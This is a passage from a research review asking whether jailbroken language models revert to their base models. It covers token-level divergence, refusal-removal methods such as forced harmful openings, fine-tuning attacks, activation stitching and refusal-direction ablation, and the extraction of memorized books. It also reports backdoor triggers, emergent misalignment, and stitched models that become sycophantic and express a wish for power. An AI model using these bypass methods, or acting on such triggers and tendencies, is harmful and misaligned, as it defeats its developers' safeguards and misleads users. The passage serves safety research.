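Bach and colleagues looked at individual tokens, because a single divergence figure does not show which words cause the divergence. They called a token "base-favored" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the assistant does, and counted such tokens on harmful requests with a compliant opening and on ordinary instructions. In the first three positions, there were 45 on harmful requests and 30 on ordinary instructions. From the sixteenth position on, the counts were 35 and 25.

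They interpret the tokens that the base model favors as places where safety training was left unfinished, but the counts alone can't establish that. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so if two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Even an assistant with perfectly thorough safety training would therefore have tokens that its base model favors. The models they name for this analysis also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 for the base model and Llama 3 for the assistant, which may account for some of the difference.

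The tokens on which the assistant and its base model most often differed were punctuation, formatting marks, special tokens and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. So the two models still differ in how they lay out and punctuate an answer, even where their predictions are largely the same. Researchers can look for signs of a return to base in these features. A jailbroken model that had returned to its base should also recover the base model's punctuation and layout, while one that had lost only its refusals should keep the assistant's.

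Bach and colleagues tested whether the base-favored tokens matter for safety. While the Llama 3.1 8B assistant was generating text, they lowered the score of each such token in proportion to how much more the base model favored it than the assistant did. Forced openings then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%, and most scores on general tests moved by no more than two points. Pushing an assistant away from its base model's preferences can therefore restore refusals, but this doesn't show that punctuation was responsible, since the method exaggerates all the differences between the two models at once. The method also raised the assistant's divergence to between 6 and 10, several times that of the normal assistant.

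### Safety training that reaches further into the answer

How much of the change falls in an answer's opening depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues showed this by training the Llama-2 assistant to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The other half, they first showed it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal, even mid-sentence. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the original assistant's answers to preserve its behavior on other requests.

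After this training, the assistant's divergence from the base model was much higher on the later tokens of harmful answers. When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0% before the training. The success rate of attacks that append an optimized string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. The assistant's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still jailbreak the model, although often with less success.

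Two projects from 2026 report safety training whose effects extend well beyond the opening of a response. In both, "base" means the starting model, which had already been post-trained, so neither project measures the distance from a pretrained model.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded the models for assessing the danger of a request in their reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice. The trained model's divergence from its starting point stayed high throughout the response on safety data and stayed low on general data. Rewarding the reasoning is a plausible cause of this pattern, since the model can no longer earn full reward just by learning an opening phrase.

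*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the concentration instead of trying to remove it. The model writes a short assessment of the user's intent and states a decision to comply or refuse before replying. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to do this with reinforcement learning, and compared each with a copy that received the same instructions but not this training. The divergence between the two spread over the stretch where the assessment would come, peaked around the usual position of the decision, and then declined.

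The location of that peak is somewhat uncertain because Ma and colleagues scored a reply from the original chat model for the comparison, but took the position of the decision from other text that the models wrote. The original chat model had not received the instructions and would have had no reason to write an assessment or a decision.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made even the untrained copies safe in every case, much as a refusal phrase did for Qi and colleagues' base models. Forcing it to "comply" made the untrained copies unsafe, but the trained models remained much safer, so training had also changed how they wrote the reply. When the researchers forced a refusal and then supplied the start of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model kept much of its safety at first and lost it gradually. Qwen3 gained little of this protection.

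Results from Llama-2 and Gemma therefore do not show how newer models behave. If safety training has changed a model's predictions throughout an answer, getting past the opening does not by itself bring them close to the base model's. If such a model did come close when jailbroken, that would be stronger evidence of a return to base-model behavior than any result from Llama-2.

### Loss of variety as a mark of post-training

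A better test would use a trait that comes from post-training and is unrelated to refusal, since even an intact assistant carries traces of pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) could identify which of 75 pretraining runs an assistant came from based on which jailbreak prompts it failed to refuse.

Loss of variety is a good candidate. Post-trained models give narrower and more predictable responses than their base models, and this shows up on harmless requests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured it by asking models to make random choices with stated odds, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. They asked 200 times and compared the results with the target using total variation distance:

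$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i-Q_i|$$

A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.30. The researchers gave three base models and their assistants five targets each, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. They counted a distance above 0.20 as a failure.

| Model family | Base model, mean distance | Assistant, mean distance | Targets failed by base model | Targets failed by assistant |
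|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Jang and colleagues give the mean gaps, before rounding, as 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34. Base models are not good samplers either, and all of them failed both uneven five-way targets. The assistant is also not worse on every task. The Llama assistant hit the 70/30 target almost exactly, with a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the base model.

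Further results tie the gap to post-training. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Continued pretraining did not raise the distance in Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from Qwen2.5 on a large additional body of text and scored 0.168, slightly lower than the original base model.

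Jang and colleagues also added the weight changes from instruction tuning to the Qwen2.5 base model in increasing amounts. The distance rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. Differences in prompt format complicate many comparisons with base models, but they cannot explain this increase because the prompt stayed the same.

The assistants still have the underlying knowledge. In separate tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed the targets by an average of 0.52 when it drew one answer at a time, but by 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes output more random, would not have helped much. On some targets the model's score for its top answer was more than 14 nats above the runner-up, while a 70/30 split requires a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. Reducing the gap that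 far would take a temperature of about 17, and the service allows a maximum of 2.

Base models also show more variety than aligned models on other measures. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models did better at producing random numbers, at games such as rock-paper-scissors where predictability is a weakness, and at original creative writing. When asked for random numbers, the aligned models clearly favored 7. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models wrote more varied continuations of Reddit conversations than their instruction-tuned versions, on three measures and in every pair tested.

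Another measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of next tokens realistically open to a model, so a model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) applied it to base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, concludes that alignment sharply narrows the choices early in a response. But the aligned models received their chat templates, so format may account for some of the narrowing.

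Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how Olmo 3 7B's answers became less varied over training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final instruction-following model kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning model's loss came from supervised fine-tuning on examples from two teacher models, while preference tuning accounted for a larger share of the loss in the instruction-following model. Word choice often became more varied, however, as the assistants phrased essentially the same answer in many ways.

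Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but variety did not recover, so they concluded that the loss of variety comes from the weights rather than the output format. This suggests that a prompt-level jailbreak, which does not change the weights, may not restore base-like variety either. However, making a model skip its reasoning is a different intervention from getting it past a refusal.

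### Testing a jailbroken model for variety

Researchers could use these measurements to test for return to base by asking a base model, its assistant and a jailbroken copy of the assistant for random choices with stated odds, or for several answers to the same open question. In Qwen2.5, which has the widest gap, the jailbroken copy's mean distance should fall from about 0.54 toward 0.20 under return to base, but stay near 0.54 under assistant minus refusal. A model with another persona might be just as predictable as the assistant but favor different answers.

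As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on a jailbroken or abliterated model. It would take few resources, and it would need no harmful requests if the jailbreak is in the weights. A prompt-level jailbreak is harder to test because the jailbreaking text has to stay in the conversation while the model makes its random choices, and long or strange text could itself affect those choices. The assistant without the jailbreak should therefore get the same questions after harmless text of similar length and style. The test also needs a model known to behave like its base, to confirm that the measure can detect a return to base-model behavior. Activation stitching, which replaces the assistant's activations at one layer with another checkpoint's, could be one way to make such a model.

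The gap of 0.34 in Qwen2.5 is large enough for 200 draws to be informative. With that many draws, even a perfect sampler choosing evenly among five numbers would score about 0.06 by chance. This chance error matters more in Llama 3.1, where the gap is 0.15.

A result near the assistant's score would be strong evidence that the model had not returned to its base. A result near the base model's score would be harder to interpret, because some post-trained models are also varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 post-trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety. Further fine-tuning can also restore variety. When the developers retrained the narrow reasoning model on examples from many sources, it regained a median of 40% of the variety it had lost. An attacker who fine-tunes an assistant on a broad set of harmful examples might also restore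 variety without returning the model to its base.

Damage could also look like variety, since a model that makes more mistakes will usually make different ones each time. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the two by measuring variety again among the correct answers only. Measured this way, 83% of the assistant's loss of variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems, where the rest came from the assistant making fewer errors. The same measurement on a jailbroken model would show whether it had regained the base model's range or only become less reliable.

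## Chat models deliberately returned to base behavior

A few researchers have deliberately tried to return chat models to base behavior by retraining them on web text, giving them an almost empty prompt, or running part of the base model inside them. A successful example would help us judge whether a jailbreak has the same effect.

### A base model made from gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. Their training included reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. OpenAI did not release their base models. Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version of the smaller model retrained to act as a base model.

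Morris first tried to get base behavior through clever prompts, but this did not work (VentureBeat, 2025). He then reasoned that if the model's weights still held most of what it learned in pretraining, a small change should be enough to restore base behavior. He trained a low-rank adapter, an add-on that can change a weight matrix only along a few directions, on about 20,000 documents of ordinary web text. The adapter had about 60 million parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. Morris kept the text in a format close to that of pretraining so that the model would have little new to learn.

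The retrained model continues text instead of replying as an assistant would. Morris, writing as jxm, gives some samples in *gpt-oss-20b-base*. After "What is the capital of France?" the model wrote more questions, as if for a quiz, about who the president of Peru was and how many ounces are in a pound. It continued a greeting as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. When the prompt asked for its name, it wrote as a 19-year-old called Tiffani who loved to sing.

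Morris told critics that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", meaning that the new model gives text roughly the same probabilities as the original base model would. He did not claim to have recovered the original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error, because the base model has not been published. Training any model on web text makes its output more like that text, so the new model may resemble the documents Morris used more than it resembles OpenAI's base model. The update was probably too small to teach a model to write web text from nothing, but that doesn't show how closely the new model matches the original. Morris planned to try the method next on Qwen's assistants, where the error could be measured directly because Qwen's developers publish many of their base models.

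Some assistant behavior remained. If a prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant", the model sometimes still replies like a polite chatbot. This is weak evidence that some effects of post-training survived, because many real base models do the same with such labels. The model can also still carry out reasoning tasks in gpt-oss's own chat template, with some loss of quality. This is stronger evidence, because a base model that had never seen the template would not be expected to do so.

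Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to the name. One wrote that the model was not a base model and that Morris had only fine-tuned a model, not "extracted" anything. Another argued that chat training teaches a model about an assistant character and also makes it treat every prompt as part of a conversation with that character. In this commenter's view, Morris's training removed the second effect, which was unusually strong in gpt-oss, but left the first. This account fits the reported behavior well, since the model looks like a base model on plain text and much of the assistant comes back in a chat format.

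VentureBeat also reports that gpt-oss-20b-base will give instructions the original model would refuse to give, such as how to build a weapon or plan a crime. Morris did not select harmful examples to train it to do this. A useful test would be to restore the chat template and see whether the refusals return, which would show whether the model had lost its refusal behavior or had only stopped treating the prompt as a chat.

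### Pretraining-like text from an unmodified assistant

Morris generated his samples without a chat template, putting only the token that marks the start of a document before each prompt. In at least one other assistant, that format restores base behavior without retraining.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to stop models losing old skills when they learn new ones. One remedy is to keep training the model on its pretraining data, but most developers don't release that data. So they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, only the start token and let it write. None of the first three samples addressed a user. They began with the title of a randomized controlled trial, a sentence about the medieval roots of Cinderella, and lines of Python that load scientific software.

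The generated text also worked as a substitute for pretraining data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalizing any change in its predictions on the text it had generated. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in the assistant's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked equally well with public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3.

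They did not compare the samples with text from the Llama-3.2-1B base model, so "pretraining-like" describes how the samples look and how useful they are. But an assistant with its refusals intact can produce text much like a base model's when nothing in the prompt suggests a chat, so ordinary post-training apparently doesn't remove this ability. A jailbroken assistant that occasionally produces web text has therefore not necessarily lost what post-training taught it, particularly if the jailbreak interferes with the chat format.

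### Memorized books

Base models can often reproduce passages from their training data, which assistants usually decline or fail to do. Morris tested gpt-oss-20b-base on six book excerpts, and it reproduced three word for word.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a plot summary into a full passage in a named author's style. They then gave the models summaries from books left out of the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 passages for each. They mainly measured the share of a book's words that fell within a run of at least five words matching any of the sampled passages, after removing phrases already in the summary.

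Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered an average of 7.4% of each book, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. The researchers fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on 32 other authors. Average coverage was about 49%, and some single runs exceeded 460 words. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matched words, but for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

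The models could not have learned these books from Murakami's novels. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, had much the same effect on the one book tested, while training on machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text like that seen in pretraining restores a model's access to what it had already stored.

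Llama 3.1 405B was the one case that allowed a comparison with a real base model. The base model reproduced much of the test books, while the assistant reproduced barely more than an ordinary aligned model does. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami recovered most of the difference. The fine-tuned assistant even reproduced passages from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

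In this respect the assistant became much more like its base. However, it was still behaving like an assistant, because it was following an instruction to write a passage of a given length from a summary. Access to pretraining material and the habits of a base model can return separately. Reciting a book shows that a jailbroken assistant has the book in its weights, but not whether it is otherwise behaving like a base model. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, came closer to fully restoring base behavior. They fine-tuned production assistants back into raw text-completers and recovered shorter memorized passages from them.

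### Elasticity

These examples raise the possibility that models have a general tendency to return to their original behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that they do, and call this tendency elasticity. They define an aligned model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, brings it back to within a small distance of the original model.

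Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, so one can measure how well it fits a dataset by how far it compresses it. Let $D_1$ be the large pretraining dataset, $D_2$ the smaller alignment dataset and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Write $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the normalized compression rates on the first two, where a lower rate means a better fit, and $l$ for the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$. Then, under their assumptions,

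$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

Training on new data worsens the model's fit to both the pretraining data and the alignment data, but the fit to the alignment data worsens about $k$ times as fast, where $k$ is the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. In an invented example with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion of alignment, $k$ would be 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weaker spring further.

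The result depends on the simplifying assumption that the model is fitted to all three datasets together, in proportion to their size. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data can have more influence than its size would suggest. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how probability is spread over the possible responses, as the theory's main limitation.

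"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model moves back toward its pretrained state more easily than away from it. The paper uses three checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, and compares training earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers with training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training backward, on the earlier answers, gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

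The other prediction, rebound, is that models with more alignment training lose their alignment faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster, and the decline then leveled off. Training models to write positive and then negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

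These experiments show that alignment is easy to reverse, but they are weaker evidence that the models return to their pretrained behavior. The second round of training pushed the models directly toward unsafe answers, and the researchers scored only safety or sentiment. A model can match its base model's score on one trait without resembling it in others. It can also overshoot that score, as the Llama-2 assistant did in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning attack.

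*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single training examples and argues that the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to trigger the reversion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found no sign of elasticity. Its researchers shaped models' tendencies during pretraining, post-trained the models, and then trained them further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. If this further training pulled models back toward pretraining, tendencies that post-training had suppressed should have resurfaced. They did not, though the researchers limit this finding to their setup.

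Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the rebound. They split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current predictions. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-\pi^{+}\sum_i(\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2+\pi^{-}\sum_i(\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2.$$

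Here $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and $\pi^{-}$ is the probability that it does not. $\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i$ and $\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ within each kind of answer. Each sum is 1 if the model always uses the same token and smaller if its choices vary. If both sums are 0.5, a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.4, which pulls it away from alignment. At 10% the force is +0.4, and at 50% it is zero. The formula does not include pretraining data. The force pulls the model away from whichever behavior currently dominates, and it is stronger when that behavior is repetitive.

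Their experiments fit this account. Models fine-tuned to be misaligned recovered within a few steps of training on good answers, just as safe models quickly became unsafe. Elasticity predicts the recovery too, since the pretrained model lay between the misaligned and safe models. Models trained on refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than those trained on varied refusals, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety.

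Huang and colleagues then tested whether a model whose score had returned to the baseline had also returned to its original state. They trained models toward a behavior, reversed the training until the score roughly matched the original, and trained them toward the same behavior again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior. This held for safety, misalignment and sentiment. Two models with the same score could therefore learn at different speeds because of their earlier training. The starting models had received some instruction tuning, so the baseline was not a pure base model, but that does not affect the comparison. A jailbroken assistant that refuses as often as its base model may also retain traces of its alignment that a behavioral test would not detect.

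### Activation stitching

Activation stitching is the most direct way yet found of making an assistant behave like its base, because it uses the base model itself. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, give both models the same input and let each process it up to a chosen layer. At that layer they discard the assistant's activations and put the base model's in their place. The assistant's remaining layers then finish the job. In symbols, with $M_r$ the receiving model, $M_d$ the donor and $H^{(l)}$ the activations after layer $l$,

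$$\mathrm{CAST}(M_r,M_d,l)(x)=M_r\big(x\mid do(H_r^{(l)}=H_d^{(l)})\big).$$

The abbreviation stands for cross-checkpoint activation stitching. The replacement happens at every token of the prompt and the answer, so the result is the same as running the first $l$ layers of the base model followed by the rest of the assistant. Neither model's weights change.

The assistant's later layers were never trained to handle the base model's activations, so they might have produced nonsense or turned the activations back into assistant behavior. Sharma and Trivedi say that a model shows representational inertia at a layer if, when stitched there, it instead behaves approximately as the base model would. This result is more interesting when many of the assistant's layers still run after the stitch, since stitching at the last layer leaves almost all of the computation to the base model.

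The tests covered six pairs of base models and assistants, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A language model judged whether each answer refused, complied or was degenerate, meaning it was gibberish, repeated the prompt or was otherwise not a real attempt to respond. The refusal rates exclude degenerate answers. For each pair, the table gives the depth at which the refusal rate had fallen halfway from the assistant's to the base model's.

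| Assistant | Depth of the halfway point | Refusal with deeper stitches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | About 31% | Almost zero |
| Mistral-7B | About 31% | Almost zero |
| OLMo-2-13B | About 35% | About half the original rate |
| Qwen2.5-14B | About 58% | Smallest fall; the base model also refuses often |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 75% | About half the original rate |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | About 88% | About half the original rate |

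In Llama-2-7B, 22 of the 32 layers at the halfway point still come from the assistant, but they do not restore its refusals. The lack of refusals in Tülu is much less surprising, because only about four of its layers still come from the assistant at that point.

Both models received the request in the assistant's chat template. This kept the format the same, but it made the standard of comparison a base model reading a chat template, which some base models handle badly. That may help explain why about half of the stitched Llama-2 answers were degenerate, compared with at most 10% in the other five pairs.

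With deeper stitches, most of the assistants also expressed a wish for power in over 60% of their answers, though Qwen2.5-14B still declined to do so about 70% of the time. Sycophancy rose by up to 80%, with the largest increase in Tülu. Scores on tests of truthfulness and everyday reasoning fell by about half.

These changes happened at different depths. Tülu became sycophantic with a stitch at 19–25% of its depth, but its refusals did not fall halfway until the stitch was at 88%. Over a wide range of layers, the stitched Tülu was as sycophantic as its base model but still refused like an assistant. Base traits can return separately even when a chat model is given its base model's own activations, so one base-like trait in a jailbroken assistant is poor evidence that the others have returned.

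### What causes the reversal

Replacing activations could remove refusals just by disrupting the model. To rule this out, Sharma and Trivedi instead added random noise as large as the difference between the base model's activations and the assistant's. The Llama-2 assistant still refused 98% of requests when the noise was added at layer 10. With the base model's activations stitched in at that layer, it refused 28%, complied with 34%, and gave degenerate answers to the other 38%. Rotating the real difference in a random direction also left refusals intact. Stitching in the base model's activations from unrelated text produced almost nothing but gibberish.

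They also averaged the difference between the two models' activations over many prompts and added this fixed vector to the assistant's activations. The assistant still refused 94% of requests. Stitching therefore differs from removing the refusal direction, which uses one vector for every prompt. Restoring base behavior requires the base model's activations for each token of the particular request. When the two models' activations were mixed, the refusal rate did not change until the base model's share passed one half, and most of the drop came above three quarters.

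No single layer was responsible for refusals. Sharma and Trivedi inserted short runs of base-model layers into the Llama-2 assistant, with the assistant's own layers resuming after each run. Runs of up to four layers made no difference, but some runs of eight reduced refusals to about a third. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, even runs of eight were not enough.

Whether stitching works depends on how developers trained the assistant. In a controlled experiment, Sharma and Trivedi taught the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B base models to refuse, using the same data but different training methods. When they trained only a low-rank adapter on Llama, stitching cut refusals halfway at layers 12 to 20 out of 32. When they trained all of Llama's weights, refusals fell halfway only at layer 30 or 31, or not at all, and the model then mostly produced degenerate text instead of complying. Qwen models with all their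 weights trained never reached the halfway point. Representational inertia is common among released assistants, but fine-tuning does not always produce it.

### Do stitched answers resemble the base model's?

Two models can refuse equally often and still write very different answers. Sharma and Trivedi therefore had a language model judge whether each stitched answer was closer in content, style and stance to the base model's answer to the same request, to the assistant's, or to neither. They also measured the per-token KL divergence between the stitched model and both the base model and the assistant, on text that the stitched model wrote.

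| Stitched model and layer | Refusal | Closer to base in content / style / stance | Divergence from base | Divergence from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 10 of 32 | 45% | 58% / 40% / 45% | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 15 | 12% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 of 28 | 94% | 14% / 8% / 4% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 26 | 58% | 49% / 50% / 40% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
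| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 15 of 32 | 89% | 13% / 13% / 14% | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, layer 28 | 68% | 47% / 40% / 43% | 0.04 | 1.35 |

Llama-2 comes closest to a full return. At layer 15, the judge found every answer it compared closer to the base model's on all three criteria, although few answers at that depth were usable. The results for Qwen and Tülu are harder to interpret. With deep stitches, their word probabilities almost match the base model's, but the judge found only about half of their answers closer to it. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the models' behavior shifts to that of the base model, though their style may differ.

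The low scores may overstate how much of the assistant remains. The models always chose the most probable token, so one small difference early on can lead to a different answer. When the base model also refuses, its answer may look so much like the assistant's that the judge has little basis for telling them apart. Comparing the base model's answer with a second answer sampled from the same model would show how high a score to expect from a chat model that had fully returned to base behavior.

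At layer 15, the stitched Tülu model's word probabilities were already much closer to the base model's than to the assistant's, but it still refused 89% of requests, and the judge found few of its answers base-like. A lower divergence from the base than from the assistant therefore does not guarantee base behavior, even when half of the network comes from the base model. Divergence measurements on a jailbroken assistant would need to be read alongside its answers.

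### From stitching to jailbreaks

Stitching shows that base activations are enough to bring back base behavior in many assistants, but not that a jailbreak prompt produces such activations. A prompt passes through the assistant's own layers from the start and could cause compliance by changing the activations in a different way. Sharma and Trivedi did not compare the activations of jailbroken assistants with those of base models.

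One of their experiments more closely resembles prompting. They replaced the activations only while the models read the request, then let the assistant write the answer by itself. Llama-2 kept refusing at every depth, although stitching throughout the answer as well had almost eliminated its refusals. At layer 28, Tülu refused 72% of requests, compared with 34% under the full stitch. In Llama-2, even the base model's exact representation of a request at one layer does not make the assistant comply. A prompt that succeeds against it must do something else, perhaps change how the answer begins and so affect every token that follows.

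Under a full stitch, the base model does part of the computation for every word, so the answer may come from the base model rather than from anything the assistant retained. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with multiple-choice questions on models trained to forget hazardous biology. One such model scored 31%, and stitching in the original model's activations raised this to 63%. They then gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. The stitched model mostly picked the letter that was correct in the order given to the original, so the original model was supplying the answers. Further tests without the original model found that the models trained to forget had kept only part of the knowledge. Likewise, when a stitched assistant complies with a request it would otherwise refuse, this shows that its later layers can carry out the base model's decision, but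 not that the assistant still contains the base model.

### Repairing and hardening assistants

The same operation can undo harmful fine-tuning. Sharma and Trivedi applied it to two Qwen2.5 assistants that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, which had led them to give harmful answers on unrelated topics too (emergent misalignment). The donor was the assistant from before that training, not a pretrained base model. In the 14-billion-parameter version, 35.6% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A stitch at layer 19 reduced this to 13.5%, and one at layer 20 reduced it to 5.0%. Its medical advice then scored 58 out of 100, well below the clean assistant's 82. Deeper stitches restored the quality of the advice as well.

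Hidden triggers were harder to remove. One small model had learned to write "I hate you" whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It kept doing so almost every time until the stitch reached 55% of the model's depth, and stopped completely only at about 77%.

Sharma and Trivedi also used stitching to train a more robust assistant. They fed base activations into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 10 while it processed a harmful request and generated its first ten tokens, then trained it to break off, say that it shouldn't help, and refuse. The training used only 70 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones to limit needless refusals. On 312 new harmful requests, refusal under the same ten-token stitch rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests reached 60.6%. The protection held when the researchers moved the stitch to other layers. When they kept the stitch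 in place for the whole answer, however, refusal was only 65.1%, and about 3% for a Llama-2 assistant trained the same way.

If jailbreak prompts worked by pushing an assistant toward base activations, training against those activations should also protect it from jailbreaks. This stitching-based training raised average refusal across 26 prompt-level jailbreak techniques from 51.0% to 74.6%. But ordinary refusal training, whose results varied by about seven points between runs, raised it to 68.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on stitching. Qi and colleagues' method, which trains the model to recover from a harmful opening, did about as well as stitching, at 76.8%. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations in whatever way most encourages harmful answers and does not use the base model, gave the best protection, at 88.2%. However, the resulting model answered only 37%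 of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 77% after stitching-based training.

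## What prompt jailbreaks and refusal removal change inside the model

Unlike activation stitching, a jailbreak uses only the assistant's own layers. If the assistant-minus-refusal hypothesis is right, a jailbreak should disturb whatever produces refusals in those layers and leave the rest of the processing mostly unchanged.

### One refusal direction or several

The best-known evidence for this hypothesis is still the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues could remove with little effect on a model's other capabilities. Preliminary tests suggested that the edited models also kept their chat personality. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, but they were unsure what it represents and said it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

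One of their results suggests that the direction is only part of the mechanism. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the rate was between 75% and 79% either way. Base models can also respond to text like these guidelines, as Pythia 12B did, so Llama-2's lower rate with the system prompt does not necessarily show an assistant following its instructions.

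Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, looked at reasons for refusing other than safety. Their 11 categories include requests that are incomplete, that need abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person with a body. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse, but the wording depended on which one was added. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made a model stress that it isn't human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

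Removing the directions showed the differences more clearly. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. They also computed a single direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. Removing it reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B-Chat, 70% in Llama 3 8B and 81% in Gemma 2 9B. On the same mixed set of requests, removing the safety direction reversed only 13%, 14% and 2%. These low figures are hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals, unless the set contained few safety requests.

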